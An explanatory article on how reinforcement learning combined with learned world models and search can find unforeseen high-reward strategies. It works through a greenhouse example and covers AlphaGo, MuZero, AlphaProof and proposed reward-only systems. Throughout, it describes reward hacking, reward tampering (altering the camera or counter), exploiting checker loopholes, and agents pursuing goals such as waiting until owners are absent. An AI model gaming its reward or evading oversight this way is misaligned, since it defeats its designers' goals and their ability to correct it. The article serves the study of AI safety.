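# Strong optimisation combined with powerful machine learning: systems that could maximise reward in ways people cannot imagine

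## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim is that a computer system that accurately learns what its actions lead to, and chooses them to get as much numerical reward as possible, will find ways of earning it that nobody considered, including some that earn more than the ways its designers intended, and will use them before people can tell what is happening. The claim comes from AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. It mainly concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Reinforcement learning has already produced significant results, including programs that beat people at chess and Go and programs that control the plasma in fusion reactors.

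The sentence makes four assertions at once:

1. The system finds options that people did not consider.
2. Some of those options score higher on the reward than the intended ones, and serve the designers badly.
3. The trained system actually pursues them.
4. People cannot tell in time to stop it.

A machine can find a solution that nobody had considered but that people still want. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a search program to design quantum optics experiments out of a fixed kit of laboratory parts. He thought the kit allowed at most nine dimensions of entanglement (roughly, nine matching states that the particles of light can share). When he came back a week later, the program had found a design with ten, which was just what he wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode among 26 accounts of machine solutions that surprised the people who built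 the machines.

The result was worse in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The designers rewarded the system for points in the game, assuming that scoring points would go with finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. The system did adopt an unintended strategy that scored better, but anyone watching could see that something was wrong.

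In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, noticing the problem took more expertise. A learned controller for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, held the plasma steady using coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose. This worked but put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to do it again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's list of actions and retrained it. People caught the problem because they knew the reactor well, and they might miss a similar one in a machine that nobody knows that well.

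It is harder to tell from behaviour whether a trained system pursues the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, but also notes that training rewards a system for what it does, and that its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. A system could earn high reward for years through habits that are not aimed at reward.

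Someone judging a particular design should therefore estimate a separate probability for each assertion, assuming the earlier ones hold. With made-up figures, these might be 90% that the system finds unconsidered options, 80% that some of them earn more reward and serve the designers badly, 50% that the trained system pursues them and 30% that people fail to notice in time. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Even a demonstration that made the first assertion certain would raise the total only to 12%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. It also argues that such a path need not involve any hostility from the machine, and none of the four assertions requires it either.

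### Reinforcement learning in a greenhouse

Reinforcement learning generalises a problem that the pathologist William Thompson posed in 1933, according to an article in The Conversation. He asked how to allot two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure as many as possible. Every choice both treats a patient and yields information. A doctor who always uses whichever treatment looks better so far may settle early on the worse one, but a doctor who keeps experimenting needlessly gives some patients the worse treatment. A reinforcement learning program likewise does not know at the start how its actions affect its reward. It has to find out by acting, which sometimes means trying things that look unpromising.

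An invented example illustrates the terms. A computer program runs a greenhouse for a season. Every morning it sets the heating, watering and lamps, and it can use a mechanical arm to prune leaves, pick fruit or move pots. At noon a camera above the benches takes a picture, and software counts the ripe tomatoes in it. That count is the day's reward. The owners want a good harvest, meaning plenty of sound fruit to sell.

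The control program is the *agent*. Everything it acts on is its *environment*, including the camera and the arm as well as the plants. An *action* is one morning's choice of settings and arm movements. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, such as temperature, soil moisture and yesterday's picture. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers the training process adjusts. The *reward* is always a single number. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, in this case the camera and its counting software.

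Training aims at reward over the long run, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The choice of γ can change which plan is best. Suppose one plan gives counts of 10, 10 and 10 over three days, and a slower one gives 4, 12 and 20. Without discounting (γ = 1), the returns are 30 and 36, so the slower plan is better. With γ = 0.5, they are 17.5 and 15, so the faster plan is better. When γ is close to 1, long preparation can produce a higher return, which affects how elaborate an unwanted strategy could be.

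A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy from then on. Value can differ greatly from immediate reward. A bench of healthy plants in flower earns nothing today because no fruit is ripe, but its value is high. The agent needs an estimate like this to have a reason to water seedlings.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the policy, the environment, the reward and the value function as elements of any reinforcement learning system, and treats a model of the environment as optional. A *world model* is a learned model of this kind that predicts what will happen after each possible action, for example how the plants will look tomorrow, and what the count will be, if the agent turns up the heat tonight. An agent that has one can *search*, which means comparing many plans by their predicted returns and choosing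 the best. With ten possible settings a day, there are ten million plans for a week. A grower who looked at one plan a minute, without sleeping, would need nineteen years to see them all. The main reason to believe that such systems find options people did not consider is that they can score a long list of plans quickly, which takes no special ingenuity.

### What learning adds and what optimisation adds

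The title of the subject joins two things, and it helps to take each away in turn.

Without optimisation, the system is only a forecaster. If somebody asked about some odd sequence of heating and pruning, a perfect forecaster of the greenhouse could predict that it would double the camera's count, but nobody would think to ask. Prediction is dangerous in this particular way only when something also searches the possibilities and picks one for its score.

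Without powerful learning, the agent would search ten million plans using a poor world model. It would choose the plan with the highest predicted count, which would probably be one that the model overrates. When the agent carried out the plan, the greenhouse would produce an ordinary count, or a bad one, and the owners could see the failure because the number they watch would not rise. When the model is accurate, the strange plan really does achieve the high count, so the number rises whether or not the harvest does.

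An agent can optimise without a world model. Trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour came before high reward, so the trained policy reflects that selection even if it doesn't compare options when it acts. Training and search are therefore both optimisation, and *optimisation pressure* is how strongly either one selects for high reward. Choosing the best of ten million plans applies much more pressure than choosing the best of ten.

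Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described checkers programs that already combined optimisation with learning. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The simplest programs gave fixed weights to features such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. A learning program would also stop from time to time, review past games and work out which weights best fitted the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that person had not foreseen. It stayed clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same strategy to a nearly empty board as to a full one, and better optimisation of the wrong weights would not have fixed this. AlphaGo, which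 beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined learning with search on a far larger scale.

### The reward and the intended goal

According to The Conversation, the hope behind reinforcement learning is that if the agent gets reward only when it does what people want, the actions that maximise reward will accomplish what people want. This hope depends on the agent having no other way to get reward.

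In the greenhouse, the condition fails immediately. A tomato that ripens in the morning and is picked that afternoon appears in one noon picture and adds one to the season's total. If the arm leaves it hanging for four days, it adds four. The owners need the fruit picked while it is sound, but the arm earns more reward by leaving it on the vine. This gap follows from the definition of the reward, and a careful designer might spot it in an afternoon, but the worry is about gaps that such a designer would miss.

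The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity standing in for the *intended goal*, which is the harvest. Rewarding the harvest itself would not work well because it comes only once, at the end of the season, and a system learning by trial and error can learn almost nothing from one number after months of daily choices. Researchers who trained agents to play NetHack, a very hard dungeon game, had the same difficulty. Winning is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal, so they commonly rewarded the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress toward winning.

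*Reward hacking* is getting high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. One kind is easy when success is judged through a camera. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover in front of the lens, where it blocked the view of the object and looked as if it had taken hold. The experimenters dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. In the greenhouse, the agent would be reward hacking if it put more red circles into the noon picture without putting more fruit on the plants. Altering the camera or the counting software would be *reward tampering*, which is reward hacking by changing the process that produces or reports the reward.

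The Conversation describes a thought experiment with the same structure. A box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera pointed at the display supplies the agent's reward. While the camera has a clear view, the agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number reaching the camera. Its experience therefore fits both accounts of what determines its reward equally well, although its designers intended only one. The greenhouse agent is in the same position every noon, when there are tomatoes both on the bench and in the picture.

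Wiener's 1960 article contains an early statement of the general problem. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and unsalable bottles bankrupt its owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

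Much of the argument depends on the condition about interruption. A wrong purpose in a slow machine does little harm if people can stop the machine and correct it. Wiener feared that a machine would act faster than people can take in what it is doing, so their criticism would come too late to be useful. An off switch is not enough if the operator can't tell when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about where the limbs are. The greenhouse owners can cut the power on any day of the season, but they have no reason to if they look only at a rising count.

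Wiener assumed that the machine would pursue the purpose it had been given. That was fair for the checkers programs, because the weights were inside the routine that picked the move. The assumption may not hold for a trained neural network. Reward shapes the network during training, but the network might learn either to pursue the count or to follow good habits about water and heat that happened to raise it. *Reward-seeking*, which means choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards, is a possible outcome of training on reward but is not part of the definition.

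### Questions for judging a design

Someone with a design on the desk can work through the following questions, each of which draws on the answers before it.

1. What does the system learn and what does it optimise, and how does that compare with systems that already exist?
2. Does reward alone shape its behaviour, or does it also learn from human examples?
3. What would a perfect maximiser of this reward do, given the actions available to it?
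4. Which high-scoring strategies has nobody on the design team imagined, and how could they look for them?
5. At what level of optimisation pressure does further reward start to cost the intended goal?
6. Does the trained system actually pursue reward, or does it merely behave as though it did in the situations tested so far?
7. If it produces a result that people do not understand, how will they judge whether the result is good?
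8. What limit on optimisation would keep most of the benefit, and who can enforce it?
9. How strong is the evidence behind each of these answers?

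## How existing systems combine learning and optimisation

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of game-playing programs that are the easiest systems to analyse because they keep learning and search in separate parts. The series began with Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many for any program to examine, so a program needs some way to guess which moves are worth examining.

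The original AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. According to *AlphaGo*, an announcement on Google's blog, the developers trained a neural network on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then had the program's networks play thousands of games against each other to get beyond imitation. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. The developers gave it the rules, and it started from random moves.

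### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned. With small changes the same loop became AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It runs as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move, meaning how promising the move looks, and a value, meaning how likely the current player is to win.
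2. A tree search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations, 1,600 of them per move in AlphaGo Zero, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It ends with its own probabilities, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's.
3. The program plays a move according to the search's probabilities and carries on against itself until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, which is the only reward.
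4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's and its value moves towards the actual result. The loop begins again with the improved network.

Each simulated continuation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search starts with moves to which the network gave a high probability and shifts towards moves with a high average value. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes that value in the average of every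 move on the path to that position.

Suppose the greenhouse agent used this search. Values are the predicted season's count as a share of the highest possible, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations:

| This morning's action | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water as usual | 0.70 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Raise the heat | 0.25 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Turn the pots so the fruit faces the camera | 0.05 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

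The next simulation tries turning the pots, although the network gave that action a low probability. If the simulation returns a value of 0.90, the average for turning the pots rises to 0.60 and the search tries it again next. If it returns 0.10, the average drops to 0.33 and the search goes back to watering.

Now suppose turning the pots ends up with 1,200 of 1,600 visits. Training pushes the network's probability for it from 5% towards 75%, and on later mornings the network proposes it from the start. A trick that took a search to find has become a habit. The quantity that training makes small is

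(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a minor term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing large. Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of visits the search gave each move and p is the network's probability for that move. The sum runs over all the moves, and that part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, the full program, which combined the network with search, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds to think per move. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, scored 3,055. Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, or odds of three to one. If each further 200 points triples those odds, the network alone would win roughly one game in 120,000 against the full program.

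Search makes AlphaGo Zero far stronger, but its network also plays well without search. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, using search and 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network came close to that rating without looking ahead at all, because it had already learned from the results of millions of searches during training. Switching off a system's search to make it safer therefore removes only some of the optimisation.

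Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, with a less human style of play.

Counting the options a system compares when it acts can greatly understate the optimisation pressure behind its choice, because training has already ruled out most of the bad ones. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games.

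Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Learning the world model

AlphaZero searched with a perfect world model because its programmers gave it the rules of each game. They couldn't do the same for a greenhouse, because nobody can write down its rules. MuZero, the next program in the series, learned its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains how.

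MuZero uses a learned function to turn what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second learned function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search then runs entirely on hidden states. Training requires only that the predicted rewards, values and moves are accurate, so the hidden state need not resemble a board or contain enough information to redraw one. This makes MuZero's plans harder to oversee than AlphaZero's. A person can set up and inspect a position that AlphaZero's search was considering, but a MuZero plan is a sequence of numbers with no agreed meaning.

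MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, the learned model remained as good as the true rules even when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because the model was less accurate there. A reviewer can test in the same way whether a new design's model is accurate enough for stronger optimisation to help, by giving the system more time to search and seeing whether the real reward keeps rising.

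A system may plan even if its code contains no world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without a built-in world model or search procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers that could read from the agent's internal activity which way it would later push each box. They could see it form a route, detect that the route was blocked and replace it. When they altered the plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent had learned something like a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

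### Move 37

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 on the right side of the board, in a spot where strong players would not have played. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report described the move as the apparent turning point.

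Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000, and Google Arts & Culture attributes that figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo therefore played the move despite having a good estimate of how strange it would look to people.

The reason is that the 2016 program used nearly the same selection formula, in which a low probability only delays a move. With P at 0.0001 and c at 1, an untried move has a bonus of 0.004 after 1,600 simulations and 0.1 after a million. Once the search has tried the move, the move's value gradually counts for more and the human-derived probability for less. The more such a system searches, the less the human behaviour it started from limits its choices. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the program must have learned the value of such moves by playing itself, and that another training run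 might never have found them.

Move 37 supports only part of the worry about reward maximisers, though people often cite it as evidence for the whole. It shows that learning and search can find a good option that experts would have passed over, and that experts watching may misjudge it for a hundred moves. It is not evidence that such options serve the designers badly. AlphaGo's reward was a win under the rules of Go, which was what its developers wanted, and all it could do was place stones.

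The probability is also weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it seems. It measures how unusual a move is among human games, and people can find unusual moves too. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from huge amounts of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning to train it on reward. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lecture uses a 2016 comparison by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which prediction is the cake, training on examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The lecture adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may now take up a much larger share of the computing.

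The reward can come from people's ratings, but for mathematics and coding problems a program can check the result. Training with these automatic checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, writing out its reasoning, and the checker compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts.

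One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two pass and earn 1 each while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens the two successes with a weight of 0.75 and weakens the six failures with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This method can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so where it can start depends on the earlier training on human text.

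The checker scores only the model's output, not how the model produced it. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reasoned soundly or guessed, and code that passes the tests gets full marks even if it does nothing else right.

*RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual formulation of reinforcement learning for language models hardly needs reinforcement learning, because the situation the model faces is just the text it has written so far. In Go, by contrast, a program has to anticipate how an opponent will change the board. The paper's description fits a model solving an equation better than it fits an agent that runs programs or uses websites, because some of the text the agent faces comes from those programs and websites.

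### AlphaProof

AlphaProof puts a language model inside the AlphaZero loop. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Finally, it tried to prove or disprove some 80 million statements, using tree search guided by its own suggestions, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. It lost one point of reward for each step, which favoured short proofs.

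For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem. It generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs its whole reinforcement learning loop on them. The table gives the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computing, measured as time on one of Google's AI chips. The olympiad problems come from past International Mathematical Olympiads, excluding geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

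| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer gained roughly ten percentage points. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem, and reached a silver-medal score together with a geometry program. Language models have since gone much further in mathematics. AlphaProof is still a useful example because its parts are visible and because it shows that reward can keep changing a system after its developers have finished testing it.

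A proof checker is about as good a grader as anyone has, but using one still took care. Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, so Hubert and colleagues had to reject any step that used it. Otherwise the system could have "proved" any theorem by writing "sorry". Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the intended problem. Inaccurate translations into Lean did no harm in training, because the system could still practise on a mistranslated problem. For the olympiad, where the meaning mattered, experts translated the questions by hand.

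### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

AlphaGo Zero is clearly a reward maximiser, unlike a model trained only to predict text. Language models in use have been trained both to predict text and to earn reward, and people disagree about which kind of training most of their abilities come from.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued at greatest length that language models rely mainly on imitation. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) holds that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways. It can search for actions that bring about some outcome, which makes it ruthless by default, or it can copy what skilled people do, which gives it roughly human faults. His July 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that language models still get most of their abilities by copying, though it accepts that reinforcement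 learning makes a large practical difference.

One argument is that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than prediction does. Prediction corrects the model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. Readers of the post objected that most of the information in a model is trivia, and that changing its goals or its way of reasoning might require very little information. The objection is a good one, and Byrnes reworded the argument's heading to refer to information instead of capability.

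Another argument is that models still reason in readable language. The reward does not depend on the reasoning being readable, so heavy reinforcement learning should let the reasoning drift towards gibberish, but mostly it hasn't. A reader replied that reasoning can remain readable while leaving out what led to the answer. Byrnes agreed that readable text could conceal some new ways of thinking, but not a complete transformation in how a model thinks.

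The most direct evidence comes from giving models without reinforcement learning more attempts. By Byrnes's account, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that if a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the version without that training could generally solve it too within about a thousand tries. Karan and Du (2025) got comparable results from a model without reinforcement learning by sampling its answers more cleverly. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked inside models and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use reasoning moves they already had, such as backtracking. Byrnes warns that all of this work used older, openly available models.

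A calculation in the post, using invented numbers, shows why such results favour imitation. Suppose random text would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a model trained by imitation solves it 0.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises that to 90%. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, imitation supplies 322 bits and reinforcement learning supplies 10, although those 10 bits turn a useless product into a reliable one.

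By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that longer reinforcement learning produced solutions to problems that the original model failed to solve however often it tried. Byrnes was not convinced and offered another explanation. If a solution takes 20 steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole solution 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

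That may be right about where abilities come from, but it gives little reassurance to someone judging a design. A strategy that nobody considered can consist entirely of familiar steps, just as AlphaGo's move 37 was an ordinary stone placed on an ordinary board. If training lets a system reach a chain of 20 steps that it couldn't reach before, anyone judging the design has a wider range of possible behaviour to consider.

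AlphaProof is also evidence that more attempts cannot always replace reinforcement learning. The final version solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and Hubert and colleagues found that versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search. But AlphaProof is a small specialised model that had an exceptional amount of reinforcement learning, so its results show what reinforcement learning can add, not how much it has added to a general chatbot.

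AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human Go and chess knowledge within days, and Byrnes saw nothing on that scale in language models. Mathematicians could quickly follow a model's new results using concepts they already had. His post came out before AI systems proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026. Those proofs make it harder to argue that models stay close to what people have already worked out, though we can't tell from a proof which stage of training made it possible.

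Commenters on both posts pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and Byrnes expects more of it to weaken whatever decency models picked up from human text. Imitating humans does not guarantee good behaviour either. According to Byrnes, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot was badly misaligned even though it had no reinforcement learning, but it misbehaved in a recognisably human way.

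How strongly a particular design optimises depends only partly on the share of reinforcement learning in its training. If a model trained only by imitation writes a thousand candidate answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, that selection supplies about 10 bits, as much as reinforcement learning did in the invented calculation. The experiments with repeated attempts show how much selection can improve the results of a model that has never been trained on reward.

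Imitation can also pass on the results of another system's optimisation. Companies often train a model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, and Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning if the stronger model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A team that uses no reward in its own training can therefore produce a model with strategies that somebody else's reward selected.

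## Proposed systems that would learn from reward alone

Language models learn from human text first and from reward later. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want machines to learn mostly or entirely from the results of their own actions, and each now has a company trying to build such a machine. Yann LeCun has proposed a different kind of system, which would plan its actions to keep a built-in score low. These systems are still only plans, and anyone judging them has to ask what would supply the reward, what the system would learn, what would do the planning and which human data it would leave out.

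### The argument that reward is enough

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the founding argument in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To get as much food as possible, a squirrel has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and anticipate other squirrels. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because they all help it eat. A greenhouse agent that maximised the noon count would likewise have to learn how plants respond to heat, how to work around a broken lamp and perhaps when the owners visit.

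The environment has to be rich enough to require all this. AlphaZero maximised its wins at chess and learned only chess. The 2021 paper also gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so the hypothesis could be true but useless to an engineer.

The argument is about where ability comes from, and it applies equally to a badly chosen reward. If a system became generally intelligent by maximising the tomato count, it would use that intelligence to maximise the count.

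### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) outline a system based on the hypothesis. They object to the way developers usually reward language models, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained like this cannot discover a strategy that the judge underrates. For example, an expert grading AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played would probably have marked it down.

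One proposal is to use *grounded* rewards, which come from measuring what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. An expert's approval of the recipe would not be grounded, because it only predicts how the cake will taste.

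The agent would run continuously for months or years, and it could take steps that look bad if they pay off later. It would plan by searching a learned world model that predicts, among other things, the reward and the agent's future conversations with the user. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and they accept that this may make the agents harder to interpret. The design leaves out most human data, but users still set the goals and give feedback.

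That feedback enters through a two-level scheme. The user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns the available measurements into a single reward. In the simplest version the network just weights them:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a measured signal, such as hours of sleep, and each w is the weight given to that signal. At the lower level, the agent acts to maximise r. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. The user might give only one rating for every thousand actions, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

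A footnote describes another view of the scheme, in which the user's feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the weighted signals are only a means of earning it. In this view, the feedback is the agent's target rather than a check on the agent.

### Sutton's Oak architecture

Sutton presented Oak, short for "options and knowledge", in a 2025 lecture. Its reward is a single number from the environment, which Oak takes as given. Everything else comes from experience, in a loop:

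1. The agent learns to recognise useful features of its situation, such as damp soil.
2. For each important feature, it sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward along the way.
3. It learns a solution, which Sutton calls an *option*: a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model that predicts where each option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
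5. It plans by chaining options together, and it keeps the features that turn out to help.

Options make long plans much easier to search. A 20-week season in the greenhouse with ten possible settings a day allows 10¹⁴⁰ plans. If the agent has learned five options that each last a week, there are about 95 trillion plans, and a good search needs to look at only a small fraction of them. The agent can then feasibly find strategies that take a whole season to produce their reward.

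The loop also makes Oak harder to review. Its designers choose the reward, but the agent invents the intermediate goals, so nobody can list them in advance. For example, the agent could make it a goal to reach a state in which its owners are away.

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left his previous employer in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The company wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the founders' "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's approximations therefore go out of date, and it has to keep updating them. Sutton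 and Javed also reject synthetic (machine-generated) training data. If they are right about constant learning, a safety test would not cover changes the agent undergoes after the test.

### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's design, from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), minimises a cost, which is mathematically the same as maximising a reward equal to the negative of that cost. The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed formula that plays the role of pain and hunger, and might rise when the machine is damaged or runs low on power. The *critic* is a learned predictor of future intrinsic cost, much like a value function. The system plans by using its world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

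"Reward alone" describes this design less well than the others. The world model learns mainly by predicting what it will observe, for example from video, and LeCun wants to minimise trial and error. The design does not rely on copying human actions or text, but people would still have to write a good intrinsic cost.

LeCun proposes making the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that learning can't make the machine's behaviour drift. Another part of the system may alter how much each term counts for the current task, but not the terms themselves. He suggests terms to encourage good behaviour, such as one that lowers the cost when nearby people seem happy. Silver and Sutton rely on correcting the reward later, but LeCun's design depends on getting the terms right at the start, because a wrong term would be unchangeable too.

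### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment in Europe up to then. The British government invested through its Sovereign AI programme. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

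Ineffable's stated mission is to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investor Sequoia Capital calls the planned system a "superlearner" and summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, "in a world built to teach it". The 2025 chapter proposed only that experience become the main source of data, so this plan leaves out more human data.

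A purpose-built world suggests a simulation, and Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a reason to distrust simulations. The simulator would also need review, because its builders decide what the agent can do and what counts as success. The superlearner would learn "from the consequences of its own actions", but that description does not specify which consequences earn reward. Anyone assessing the system would need to know that, and whether it plans with a learned world model, as MuZero does.

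In earlier statements, Silver backed the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice when it was causing distress and change course, which is essentially the two-level scheme. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research, and that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers".

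### Google DeepMind's routes to superintelligence

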